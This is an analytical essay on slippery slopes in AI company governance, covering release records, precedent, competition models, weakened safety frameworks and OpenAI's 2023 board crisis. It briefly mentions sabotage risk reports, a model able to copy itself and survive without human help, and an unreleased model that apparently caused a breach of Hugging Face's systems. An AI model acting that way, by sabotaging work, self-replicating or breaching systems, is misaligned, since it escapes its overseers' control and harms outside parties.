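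Most customers and many officials find AI complex and can't test a frontier model themselves, so a developer's approval probably influences them a good deal if they trust the developer. It should influence the developer's own testers much less. Treating others' approval as evidence becomes unreliable when everyone does it. A hospital may buy an agent because banks use it, the banks may use it because the regulator hasn't objected, and the regulator may be reassured that banks are using it. All three are then relying on the developer's tests.

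How much we can learn from an uneventful record depends on how often we would expect trouble. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in one session out of 100. Its chance of getting through 1,000 sessions without a wrong deletion would be about 1 in 23,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that its error rate is lower than 1 in 100. The same evidence applies to the next version if somebody would have noticed wrong deletions and if that version and its users are much like the last.

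Suppose that ten releases have passed without a disaster. If each had a one-in-four chance of causing one, such a record would occur only about 6% of the time, so we can be fairly confident that the risk is lower. But if the chance were 1 in 100, it would occur about 90% of the time. Someone who initially thought that 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 were equally likely should still give the higher figure a probability of 47.5%. The record therefore does little to distinguish between the two figures, even though the difference matters enormously when a disaster could kill thousands of people.

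A developer may have billions of conversations to learn from even if it has made only ten releases, and those conversations help with ordinary faults. But very few of them come from people who want to make a biological weapon and are skilled enough to come close, and only those people test the safeguards against it. If the old model couldn't have helped them anyway, we learn nothing from its clean record about the safeguards on a new model that could. The record is stronger evidence if the company knows that capable attackers tried and failed.

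Ziosi and colleagues note that data on rare, severe harms are sparse or absent, so companies may have to rely on experts' estimates. An alternative is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI writes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs. It concedes that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. For the same reason, safety at one level is limited evidence of safety at the next.

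People can also misread a record because of who keeps it. Volokh describes an erroneous evaluation slope, in which A seems to have worked better than it did and so wins support for B. He thinks this is more likely when the benefits are easier to see than the harms, or when A's backers evaluate it. Both conditions are common in AI companies. A company can count an agent's sales every day, while the harm may fall on outsiders who never learn what caused it. The company that launched the agent also usually writes the evaluation. Volokh advises negotiating the evaluation method before agreeing to A. For example, a safety lead could support a pilot only if another team chooses the measures and publishes the results to all staff.

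A company can also learn from bad events, if it looks beyond its releases. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's rewrite of its framework followed a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An unreleased OpenAI model caused the breach, so anyone counting only uneventful releases would have missed it.

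### From one page to a rulebook

A company's written rules can build up rather like case law. The best-known example is Facebook's rules on what users may post. For *The New Governors*, Kate Klonick (2018) interviewed people who had made these decisions. In 2009, Facebook's moderators worked from about a page of things to delete, including Hitler and naked people, and removed anything else that made them feel bad. As the number of posts grew and Facebook hired moderators with different backgrounds, it replaced this approach with detailed rules. Moderators learned to reason from examples and analogies, as lawyers do, and passed difficult cases up to more senior staff.

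At Facebook, a decision about one photograph helped to produce a general exception, as a legal decision might. In 2016, the company removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because its rules banned images of naked children. It restored the picture after protests that began in Norway. The following month, it announced that it would allow more newsworthy posts that would otherwise break its rules.

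Facebook later set up the Oversight Board, perhaps the closest thing to a court that a technology company has created. The Board began taking cases in 2020. It publishes its reasons, and under its charter it should treat earlier decisions as highly persuasive in similar cases. Facebook, now Meta, must carry out the Board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it may reject the Board's wider recommendations.

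In May 2021, the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. But it objected that Facebook's rules didn't provide for an indefinite suspension, and told the company to choose a penalty consistent with those for other users. A month later, Facebook set a two-year suspension and published a scale of penalties for similar cases. The duty to treat like cases alike constrained Facebook somewhat, but only because it had agreed to let the Board judge its decisions. Facebook also kept its power to rewrite the rules. The company, by then renamed Meta, loosened several of them in January 2025, and the Board later criticised it for acting hastily.

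AI companies need such a system less for releases. Facebook needed consistent rules because thousands of people were making millions of similar decisions. At an AI company, a few executives decide on perhaps a dozen major releases a year and can discuss each one. Precedents seem more likely to develop from decisions about customers. Anthropic, for example, exempts some trusted users from the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. Staff who handle many applications for these exemptions will probably start comparing each applicant with those they have already accepted.

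The Responsible Scaling Officer is the nearest thing Anthropic has to a judge, with duties that include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The policy doesn't require the officer to publish these calls or follow earlier ones. When Anthropic finds a rule unclear, it often rewrites it. In 2024, for example, it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months. A court would have had to interpret the old deadline, but Anthropic could also change it.

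A promise about one model has also led Anthropic to be more cautious with the next. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold at which its policy required such an analysis, but it published the report anyway because of the earlier promise. Precedent can therefore help people who want A without B, if they get the company to attach a safeguard to A and promise to apply it to later releases.

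### Asking to be let in

Treating like cases alike can also widen access directly. In Volokh's example of an equality slope, step A gives parents publicly funded vouchers for private secular schools, and step B adds religious schools. Going straight to B would fail with only 50% of the vote, but A passes with 60%. Once A is in place, some voters who wanted no vouchers at all think it unfair to exclude religious schools, so B also gets 60%. A court might also order the state to include religious schools, whatever the voters want.

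A restricted release creates a similar grievance. Once some organisations have a model, others ask why they can't have it, and staff who would have been happy to withhold it from everyone may find it hard to defend withholding it from only some. But the excluded organisations seldom have a legal right to equal access, because a company can generally choose its customers. Competition law sometimes requires a dominant firm to supply others, discrimination law prohibits some reasons for refusing, and a company may have promised access in a contract. None of these normally entitles an organisation to a model merely because a similar organisation has it.

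A dispute of this kind arose in June 2026 over Mythos, an Anthropic model that security teams use to find flaws in software. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, from all users because of a US government order restricting foreign access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including the network company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept an older preview version. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

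BanklessTimes' *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions* (2026) reported on 15 June that a group of security experts had asked the US government to ease the limits it had imposed. By 24 June, the government also faced a lawsuit over its order. An argument about equal treatment works better against a government than against a company, because courts can require a government to justify the distinctions it draws.

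The episode also shows that equal treatment doesn't always mean more access. An order aimed at foreigners had caused American customers to lose access too, and someone who dislikes unequal access can be satisfied if everyone has the model or if nobody does. In Volokh's voucher example, the voters who objected to leaving out religious schools would have preferred no vouchers to vouchers for secular schools only.

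Less than two weeks after the experts' request, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The request may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. A longer list strengthens the next applicant's case, because a security firm that is still excluded can probably find a similar firm on it. ENISA couldn't make that argument, since the list was for American organisations.

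## What does competition add to the legal models?

An AI company's first step can change what its rivals do as well as what the company itself does later, and the company has no say in its rivals' decisions. The legislature in Volokh's model is the only lawmaker in its territory, so whatever follows from its first step has to come from its own members, voters or courts. Competition also matters to people who are refused something. While a resident who wants street cameras has no second city council to ask, an organisation that the US government leaves off its list for Mythos can look for a similar model from another company.

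Rivals are therefore the "others" that a single company lacks. A single company with a fixed ranking of outcomes and accurate forecasts can't slide into an outcome it didn't want, but two such companies can reach one that neither wanted. It is harder to tell whether one of them pushed the other into it.

### Would the rival have released anyway?

Suppose two companies, Ash and Birch, have each built an agent that can work unsupervised, and each must decide whether to release it. The invented figures below combine a company's profit with the damage it expects to suffer if something goes wrong.

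| | Birch holds back | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash holds back** | 6 each | Ash 2, Birch 8 |
| **Ash releases** | Ash 8, Birch 2 | 4 each |

If Ash holds back, Birch gets 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If Ash releases, Birch gets 4 by releasing and 2 by waiting. Birch releases either way, so Ash's release doesn't make Birch's more likely. There is no slippery slope here, though an observer who saw Ash release on Monday and Birch on Friday might think the first release led to the second. Both companies would have preferred the 6 they would have got if both had waited to the 4 they got.

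Now suppose the agents are more dangerous, so that a lead over the other company is worth less than the risk it brings:

| | Birch holds back | Birch releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash holds back** | 6 each | Ash 1, Birch 5 |
| **Ash releases** | Ash 5, Birch 1 | 3 each |

Birch does better to hold back if Ash holds back, by 6 to 5, but to release if Ash releases, by 3 to 1. Here Ash's release changes Birch's best choice, so this is a slippery slope in Volokh's sense.

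Ash also does best when both companies hold back, but it might still release first because it has to guess what Birch will do. If Ash thinks Birch is as likely to release as not, holding back is worth 3.5 on average and releasing is worth 4. Releasing is the better choice whenever Ash thinks the chance that Birch will release is above one in three, so a rumour about Birch's plans could be enough to start the slide.

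The case where Birch releases regardless is more complicated if the companies face that choice again with every new model. Suppose each company holds back until the other releases, then releases every time afterwards. A company that breaks this truce earns 8 once and 4 in each later round, instead of 6 every round. If each round has at least an even chance of leading to another, a company gains nothing by breaking the truce. Under such a truce, one company's release would cause the other's.

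*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) suggests that the level of danger decides which table applies. In its model, if the risk is low relative to the profits, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. If the risk is high, the firm prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too. The same two companies could therefore move from the first situation to the second as their AI systems became more dangerous.

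It is hard to tell from executives' statements which situation their companies are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, and Dario Amodei agreed. But companies in either table would prefer a joint pause to a joint release, so these answers don't show whether a company would keep to the pause when it could gain by breaking it. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, which suggests he expects somebody would break a pause.

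### How far teams cut their precautions

Releasing or holding back is a crude choice, since a company can also release a model a little earlier with a little less testing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams choose how careful to be. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
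2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The "enmity" *e* runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

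Take teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and that victory is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

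*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its victory riskier. A high *μ* raises safety because skill then matters more than haste.

All the teams cut safety to the same level, so the most capable one wins. It would also have won if they had all been careful, but with less danger.

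The most capable team also wins when teams know more about capabilities, but the teams choose how much risk to take differently. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader takes just enough risk to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it. The leader's safety is then its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety of 0.6. If the runner-up closes half the gap, the leader's safety falls to 0.3.

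With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity cuts the 60% to 20%. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field then makes it more likely that the winner is capable enough to win without taking risks.

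The model calculates only where the teams end up, which is the point where no team would gain by changing its own level of safety while the others kept theirs the same. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that in a long race the teams could get there by a ratchet, each trimming its precautions slightly in response to the others. That process would be a slippery slope, but the model's formulas don't describe it.

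### Seeing a rival stop

Later models change two of these conclusions. One is that knowing about rivals is dangerous. In the 2013 model, teams choose only once, so a leader can use what it knows about a rival only to judge how far it can cut safety and stay ahead. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms watch each other over time, so a firm that knows its rival is watching can stop to encourage the rival to stop too. If firms are slow to learn what their rivals have done, a firm that stops may lose ground for a long time before its rival follows, and both may keep racing until disaster.

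More openness doesn't always help, even there. If a firm suspects its rival may never stop, faster news can lead it to wait for proof instead of stopping first. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where firms can also pause and restart, secrecy again makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until deployment can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Rivals may therefore find it harder to respond at the time to an autonomy step taken only inside a company, and may have more reason to fear steps they can't see.

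The other change concerns whether one company can commit itself to restraint, which teams in the 2013 model cannot do in advance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As in the 2013 model, splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects success to leave it worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. But if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026).

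The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how much companies slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing laboratories that take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A limit on research shared by all three would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. However, Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario, then set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed racing speed. That strength is what such a race would require, and it isn't an estimate of how strong competition actually is.

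Competition can even delay a release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait, letting a rival run the experiment and learning from the result. If a company fears embarrassment more than lost sales, a rival's release may be a good reason to wait.

### Do companies react to each other's releases?

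Companies have reason to react to rivals' new models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and rivals' newer models took about four-fifths of what it lost. Customers with long contracts are probably slower to leave. And because the whole market was growing so fast, the typical leading model still on sale a year later earned about as much on OpenRouter as before.

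Google's response to ChatGPT is one of the clearer cases. Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had given the public only limited access to it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google had said in a presentation that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take in releasing such technology. Google began opening its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March. If the report is right, ChatGPT's release changed how much risk Google would accept as well as when it released a chatbot.

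There is also direct evidence about release timing. A week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that American laboratories responded partly by publishing models whose weights anyone could download, as DeepSeek had. When another Chinese company, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American companies brought out new models within days. Training a frontier model takes longer than that, so Kimi K3 can at most have changed when the companies launched models that were already nearly finished. Taboga found no public evidence that they had been holding these models in reserve.

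An experiment can more easily show whether people are reacting to a competitor or acting alike by coincidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired over 300 people in a game where each round offered a Safe or an Unsafe move. Unsafe moves paid more and advanced a player one and a half steps instead of one, but raised that player's risk of a setback. Players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and also when they had fallen behind. The researchers looked for these patterns after their preregistered predictions, about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it, had failed. The players also weren't companies, and an opponent's risk-taking couldn't cause them a setback, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

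Many experts consider competition one of the most serious problems in AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Races between developers or states tied for the highest severity score among 24 risks. On average, those who rated this risk gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. They put the chance at about 7% with pragmatic countermeasures. One expert predicted that firms would release models even when they privately thought serious harm was probable. Another thought developers could reduce the pressure to race quite easily, for example by forming a jointly owned insurance company that would police its members.

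The experts were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and people who answer such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm competition might do, not whether one company's release makes another's more likely. Experts could give the same answers even if they thought every company would release its AI regardless of what its rivals did.

Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought competition would keep any developer from withholding a capability that its rivals were selling. But competition also gives companies a reason to keep their best research models to themselves, so a rival's access step might instead lead a company to take an autonomy step internally.

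Executives' own explanations also deserve some caution, because blaming competitors is a convenient way to justify a release the company wanted anyway. Altman's remark is more useful than most because he made it at the time and it committed OpenAI to something, but we can't tell from it whether any release was tested less.

### Can competition spread good practice?

Amodei argues that competition can also push companies toward responsible practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and says Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top" by getting companies to compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) explains that this means proving a responsible practice is workable, then letting competition for staff, customers and good publicity push other companies to adopt it. It does not mean building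 safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

His main evidence comes from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since a small number of researchers are very valuable to all of these companies. But he doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check whether the companies adopted the practices.

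Outsiders can check companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Competition may have contributed to this, but so did governments, which asked companies for such policies before summits in Britain and South Korea. Weaker rules can spread the same way, as GovAI's researchers feared when Anthropic dropped its commitment on absolute risk.

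In October 2026, replying to Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI, Amodei also listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one was to keep the Mythos models from general release between February and June, which Amodei thought had probably sacrificed much of a lead of several months. Such sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic means what it says, but not that other companies followed its example. One item is even evidence that they didn't, since Amodei said Anthropic's biological safeguards were so strict that rivals sometimes used them as a selling point against it.

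The strategy also has a drawback, which Amodei admits. A leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but by leading it also speeds up the whole field. If a competitor responds to Anthropic by copying its risk reports and training its next model faster, the net effect could be good or bad.

Karpf doubts that voluntary examples will last. Amodei said Anthropic would, on its own, bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access much like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that evaluators paid a fraction of what the staff earn will end up applying for jobs at the company. He also thinks all of Amodei's proposals favour Anthropic. That may be true, but a company usually benefits when its rivals have to match its standards, so the benefit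 doesn't show whether the standards are good.

Competition seems most likely to spread practices that are cheap, visible and attractive to recruits. Slowing down is neither cheap nor visible, and it doesn't always attract recruits. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so each company still gains as much from speed as before. Amodei doesn't rely on example alone to slow development, since his November essay asks for legislation on its pace.

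People can disagree about whether companies are in a race to the top or a race to the bottom. Biologists who put up with Anthropic's filters because they can use another company's model would lose that alternative if every company adopted similar filters. For those biologists, the spread of good practice would be a slippery slope.

### When states compete for companies

Legislatures sometimes compete. An American company can register in any state, wherever it does business, and pays that state fees. The state's law then governs most dealings between the company's managers and shareholders. In the late nineteenth century New Jersey attracted large companies by relaxing its rules, for instance by letting one company own shares in another. Delaware copied much of New Jersey's law in 1899. When New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, companies turned to Delaware. New Jersey soon repealed most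 of the changes but never won the companies back.

This is close to what AI companies fear. One state loosened its rules, which led another to do the same. The state that later tightened its rules lost the business without stopping the practice.

Legal scholars still disagree about where such competition leads. William Cary argued in 1974 that states were racing to the bottom, because managers choose where to register and favour laws that protect them from shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad rules, so managers had reason to choose good ones. Robert Daines found in 2001 that companies registered in Delaware were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the advantage was limited to smaller companies and disappeared after 1996.

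States still compete for company registrations. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, Tesla moved its registration to Texas. In March 2025, with other companies leaving or threatening to leave, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner. Texas and Nevada passed their own company-friendly laws within months.

Winter's argument works only if the people whom bad rules would hurt are also the people setting the price. This is true of shareholders, and of an AI company's customers when the danger is that an agent will delete their files. Those customers may well pay more for a careful agent. But the victims of a biological attack may not have bought anything from the company whose model helped the attacker, so their losses don't reduce its sales in advance. Competition should therefore protect customers more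 than it protects everyone else.

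## Can anything bind a company as a constitution binds a legislature?

People whom competition doesn't protect may still accept an AI company's first step if they can trust something else to prevent the second. Volokh makes this argument about constitutions in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*. He describes supporters of gun rights who think a register might help solve some crimes but oppose it because it could lead to confiscation. If the constitution protects even a limited right to own guns, they have less to fear from a register and can support it. A firm limit on the second step therefore makes the first easier to pass. Without that limit, most voters may reject a first step they think is good policy, just as the safety lead in the earlier example should have opposed a worthwhile pilot.

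Volokh cautions that the limit reassures only people who trust the courts, and that a right can change attitudes so much that judges or voters eventually undo A as well. Something like this may have happened after he wrote. In 2008 the US Supreme Court recognised an individual right to keep a gun at home, but described several existing controls as presumptively lawful. In 2022 it struck down New York's strict rules on carrying guns in public.

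A limit doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. With the earlier figures, the safety lead should back the pilot if the chance that a general release follows is below 40%, so a promise that holds two times in three is good enough. If the harm to outsiders were 350 instead of 35, that chance would have to be below 3%. So a promise that is reliable enough for an agent that sometimes pays the wrong invoice may be nearly useless for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

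To judge how reliable a limit is, an employee or customer can ask who is able to change it, who is able to enforce it, and what a breach costs. A constitutional right does well on all three:

| Limit on B | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the US Constitution | Normally two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Courts, when someone affected sues | The offending law has no effect |
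| Safety framework | The company's board | Mostly the company itself | Bad publicity, perhaps resignations |
| Charter with a public mission | Directors and shareholders | Large shareholders | A lawsuit that the directors would probably win |
| Trust or independent board | Usually insiders | Trustees or directors | Executives' jobs |
| Contract | The parties | The parties | Damages or lost business |
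| Evaluators inside the company | The company and the evaluators | The evaluators, by publishing | Bad publicity |
| Statute | A legislature, by ordinary majority | Public officials | Usually a fine |

### From a promise to pause to a public goal

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came closest to a constitutional limit. As GovAI explains, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. An employee who feared a dangerous model without safeguards could still help build a harmless one, because the company had ruled out the dangerous one in writing. The main exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

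In October 2024 Anthropic kept the promise but made its terms more flexible. It stopped specifying tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious about known ones. If a model could copy itself and survive without human help, the company no longer had to strengthen safeguards automatically, only to run more tests and speed up its preparations. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk.

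OpenAI's April 2025 clause, which lets it adjust its requirements after a rival's unsafe release, was therefore not the first of its kind. OpenAI explained in its framework that such a release could raise the risk of severe harm in the world and limit how much its own safeguards could reduce that risk. The argument is reasonable, but the clause makes the promise less useful to a worried employee, because whether the promise holds now depends partly on a rival that neither the employee nor OpenAI controls.

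In February 2026 Anthropic went further and divided its policy in two. One part contains plans that it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone, for fear of leaving the lead to careless rivals. Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both of which concern models that could roughly double the pace of AI research:

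- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

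Anthropic makes no promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is probably the situation its employees fear most. Even in the other two situations, it has to assess its rivals' progress or precautions from incomplete information, and it says it will often have to rely on its best judgement.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to meet it. It counts this kind of pressure to meet goals among the policy's past successes, since safety work can otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the company is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead release models when it finds its own arguments reasonable.

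The policy is easy to change, because the board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving a new version. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so employees may get no warning. Anthropic lists four more revisions between April and July 2026. One of the April revisions gave the Trust its power to request outside reviews, so not every revision loosened the rules. But someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 because of the promise to pause had already helped build more than two years' worth of models when Anthropic dropped the promise, and could not take that work back.

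### The study behind the July headlines

In July 2026 NPR stations carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which reported that leading AI companies had backed away from some of their safety protocols. The study was the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute's researchers collected public documents and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, and then averaged the areas.

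Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Five of the nine companies had published safety frameworks, and four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. In Krishan (2026), *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Sabina Nong, who led the collection of evidence, says that Google DeepMind and Meta "voided those commitments entirely". She also says that Anthropic will now consider a pause only if its competitors do the same, but this leaves out Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead.

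The grades are partly subjective. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long urged aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. The institute also warns that it can't verify what companies report. But the finding about promises to pause depends much less on the experts' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

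The grades also don't measure reliability. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", yet Anthropic still got the highest grade for its framework, a B−. Its current rules may well be the best, but an employee deciding whether to support step A needs to know whether those rules will still be in place when step B comes up. Four of the five companies have weakened their promises, which is discouraging for that employee. The four haven't necessarily taken the steps they once ruled out, since a company can weaken a promise long before it would have had to keep it.

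### Five days in November

A board that can dismiss the chief executive looks like a much firmer limit on a company than a policy document. OpenAI had such a board in 2023. It belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the whole company, and its directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's mission, not to shareholders. OpenAI advised investors to think of their investment as a donation.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit. Five days after the dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors responsible were leaving the board. A law firm that later reviewed the events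 found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal.

The board gave way because it would otherwise have been left in charge of a laboratory with hardly any staff, not because anyone had legally overruled it. The dispute wasn't openly about whether to release a particular model, so we can't infer from it how the board would have fared if it had only blocked a launch. But an employee who had relied on the board to prevent step B would have learned that its power over executives depended on the staff's consent.

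*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, builds a general argument on this episode. It starts from a 2017 paper by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who described how a public company can lose its social aims even if its shareholders support them. Suppose a shareholder's stake is worth 100. A bidder offers 110 and plans to raise profits by polluting, and the shareholder would give up 50 to prevent that. A sole owner would refuse. But if the shareholder has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome, the pollution counts for 0.05 against a gain of 10, so the shareholder sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore adopt the polluting strategy before a bidder can. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", and their remedies mostly move power from ordinary shareholders to a board or a controlling owner.

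OpenAI and Anthropic both did something like this, but according to the chapter, they were guarding against the wrong people. They gave shares, or rights to future profits, to employees and suppliers who were hard to replace. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders" and argues that they will push an AI company towards profit as surely as shareholders would, by threatening to withdraw their labour or computers. At OpenAI, many employees stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

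Money may not have been the employees' main reason, though. Some were loyal to Altman, and many were angry that the directors had explained so little. The episode shows that irreplaceable staff can defeat a board, whatever their aim. The same pressure could also work in favour of safety. If several hundred researchers threatened to leave over a reckless release, directors would find them just as hard to ignore.

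The chapter dates from March 2025, when both companies were private. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so the original version of amoral drift is now relevant to it too. The founders' special share should protect the company from a hostile bid, but it offers no protection against employees or suppliers.

### Missions that few people can enforce

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's main business has been one since October 2025. This status lets directors put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, as the *Amoral Drift* chapter explains, only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce the balance, not people harmed by a release, and courts defer to directors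 who decide carefully and without conflicts of interest.

The chapter finds a similar gap in Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. They might sue trustees who cost them money, but they would be unlikely to sue over the release of a dangerous but profitable model that the trustees had allowed.

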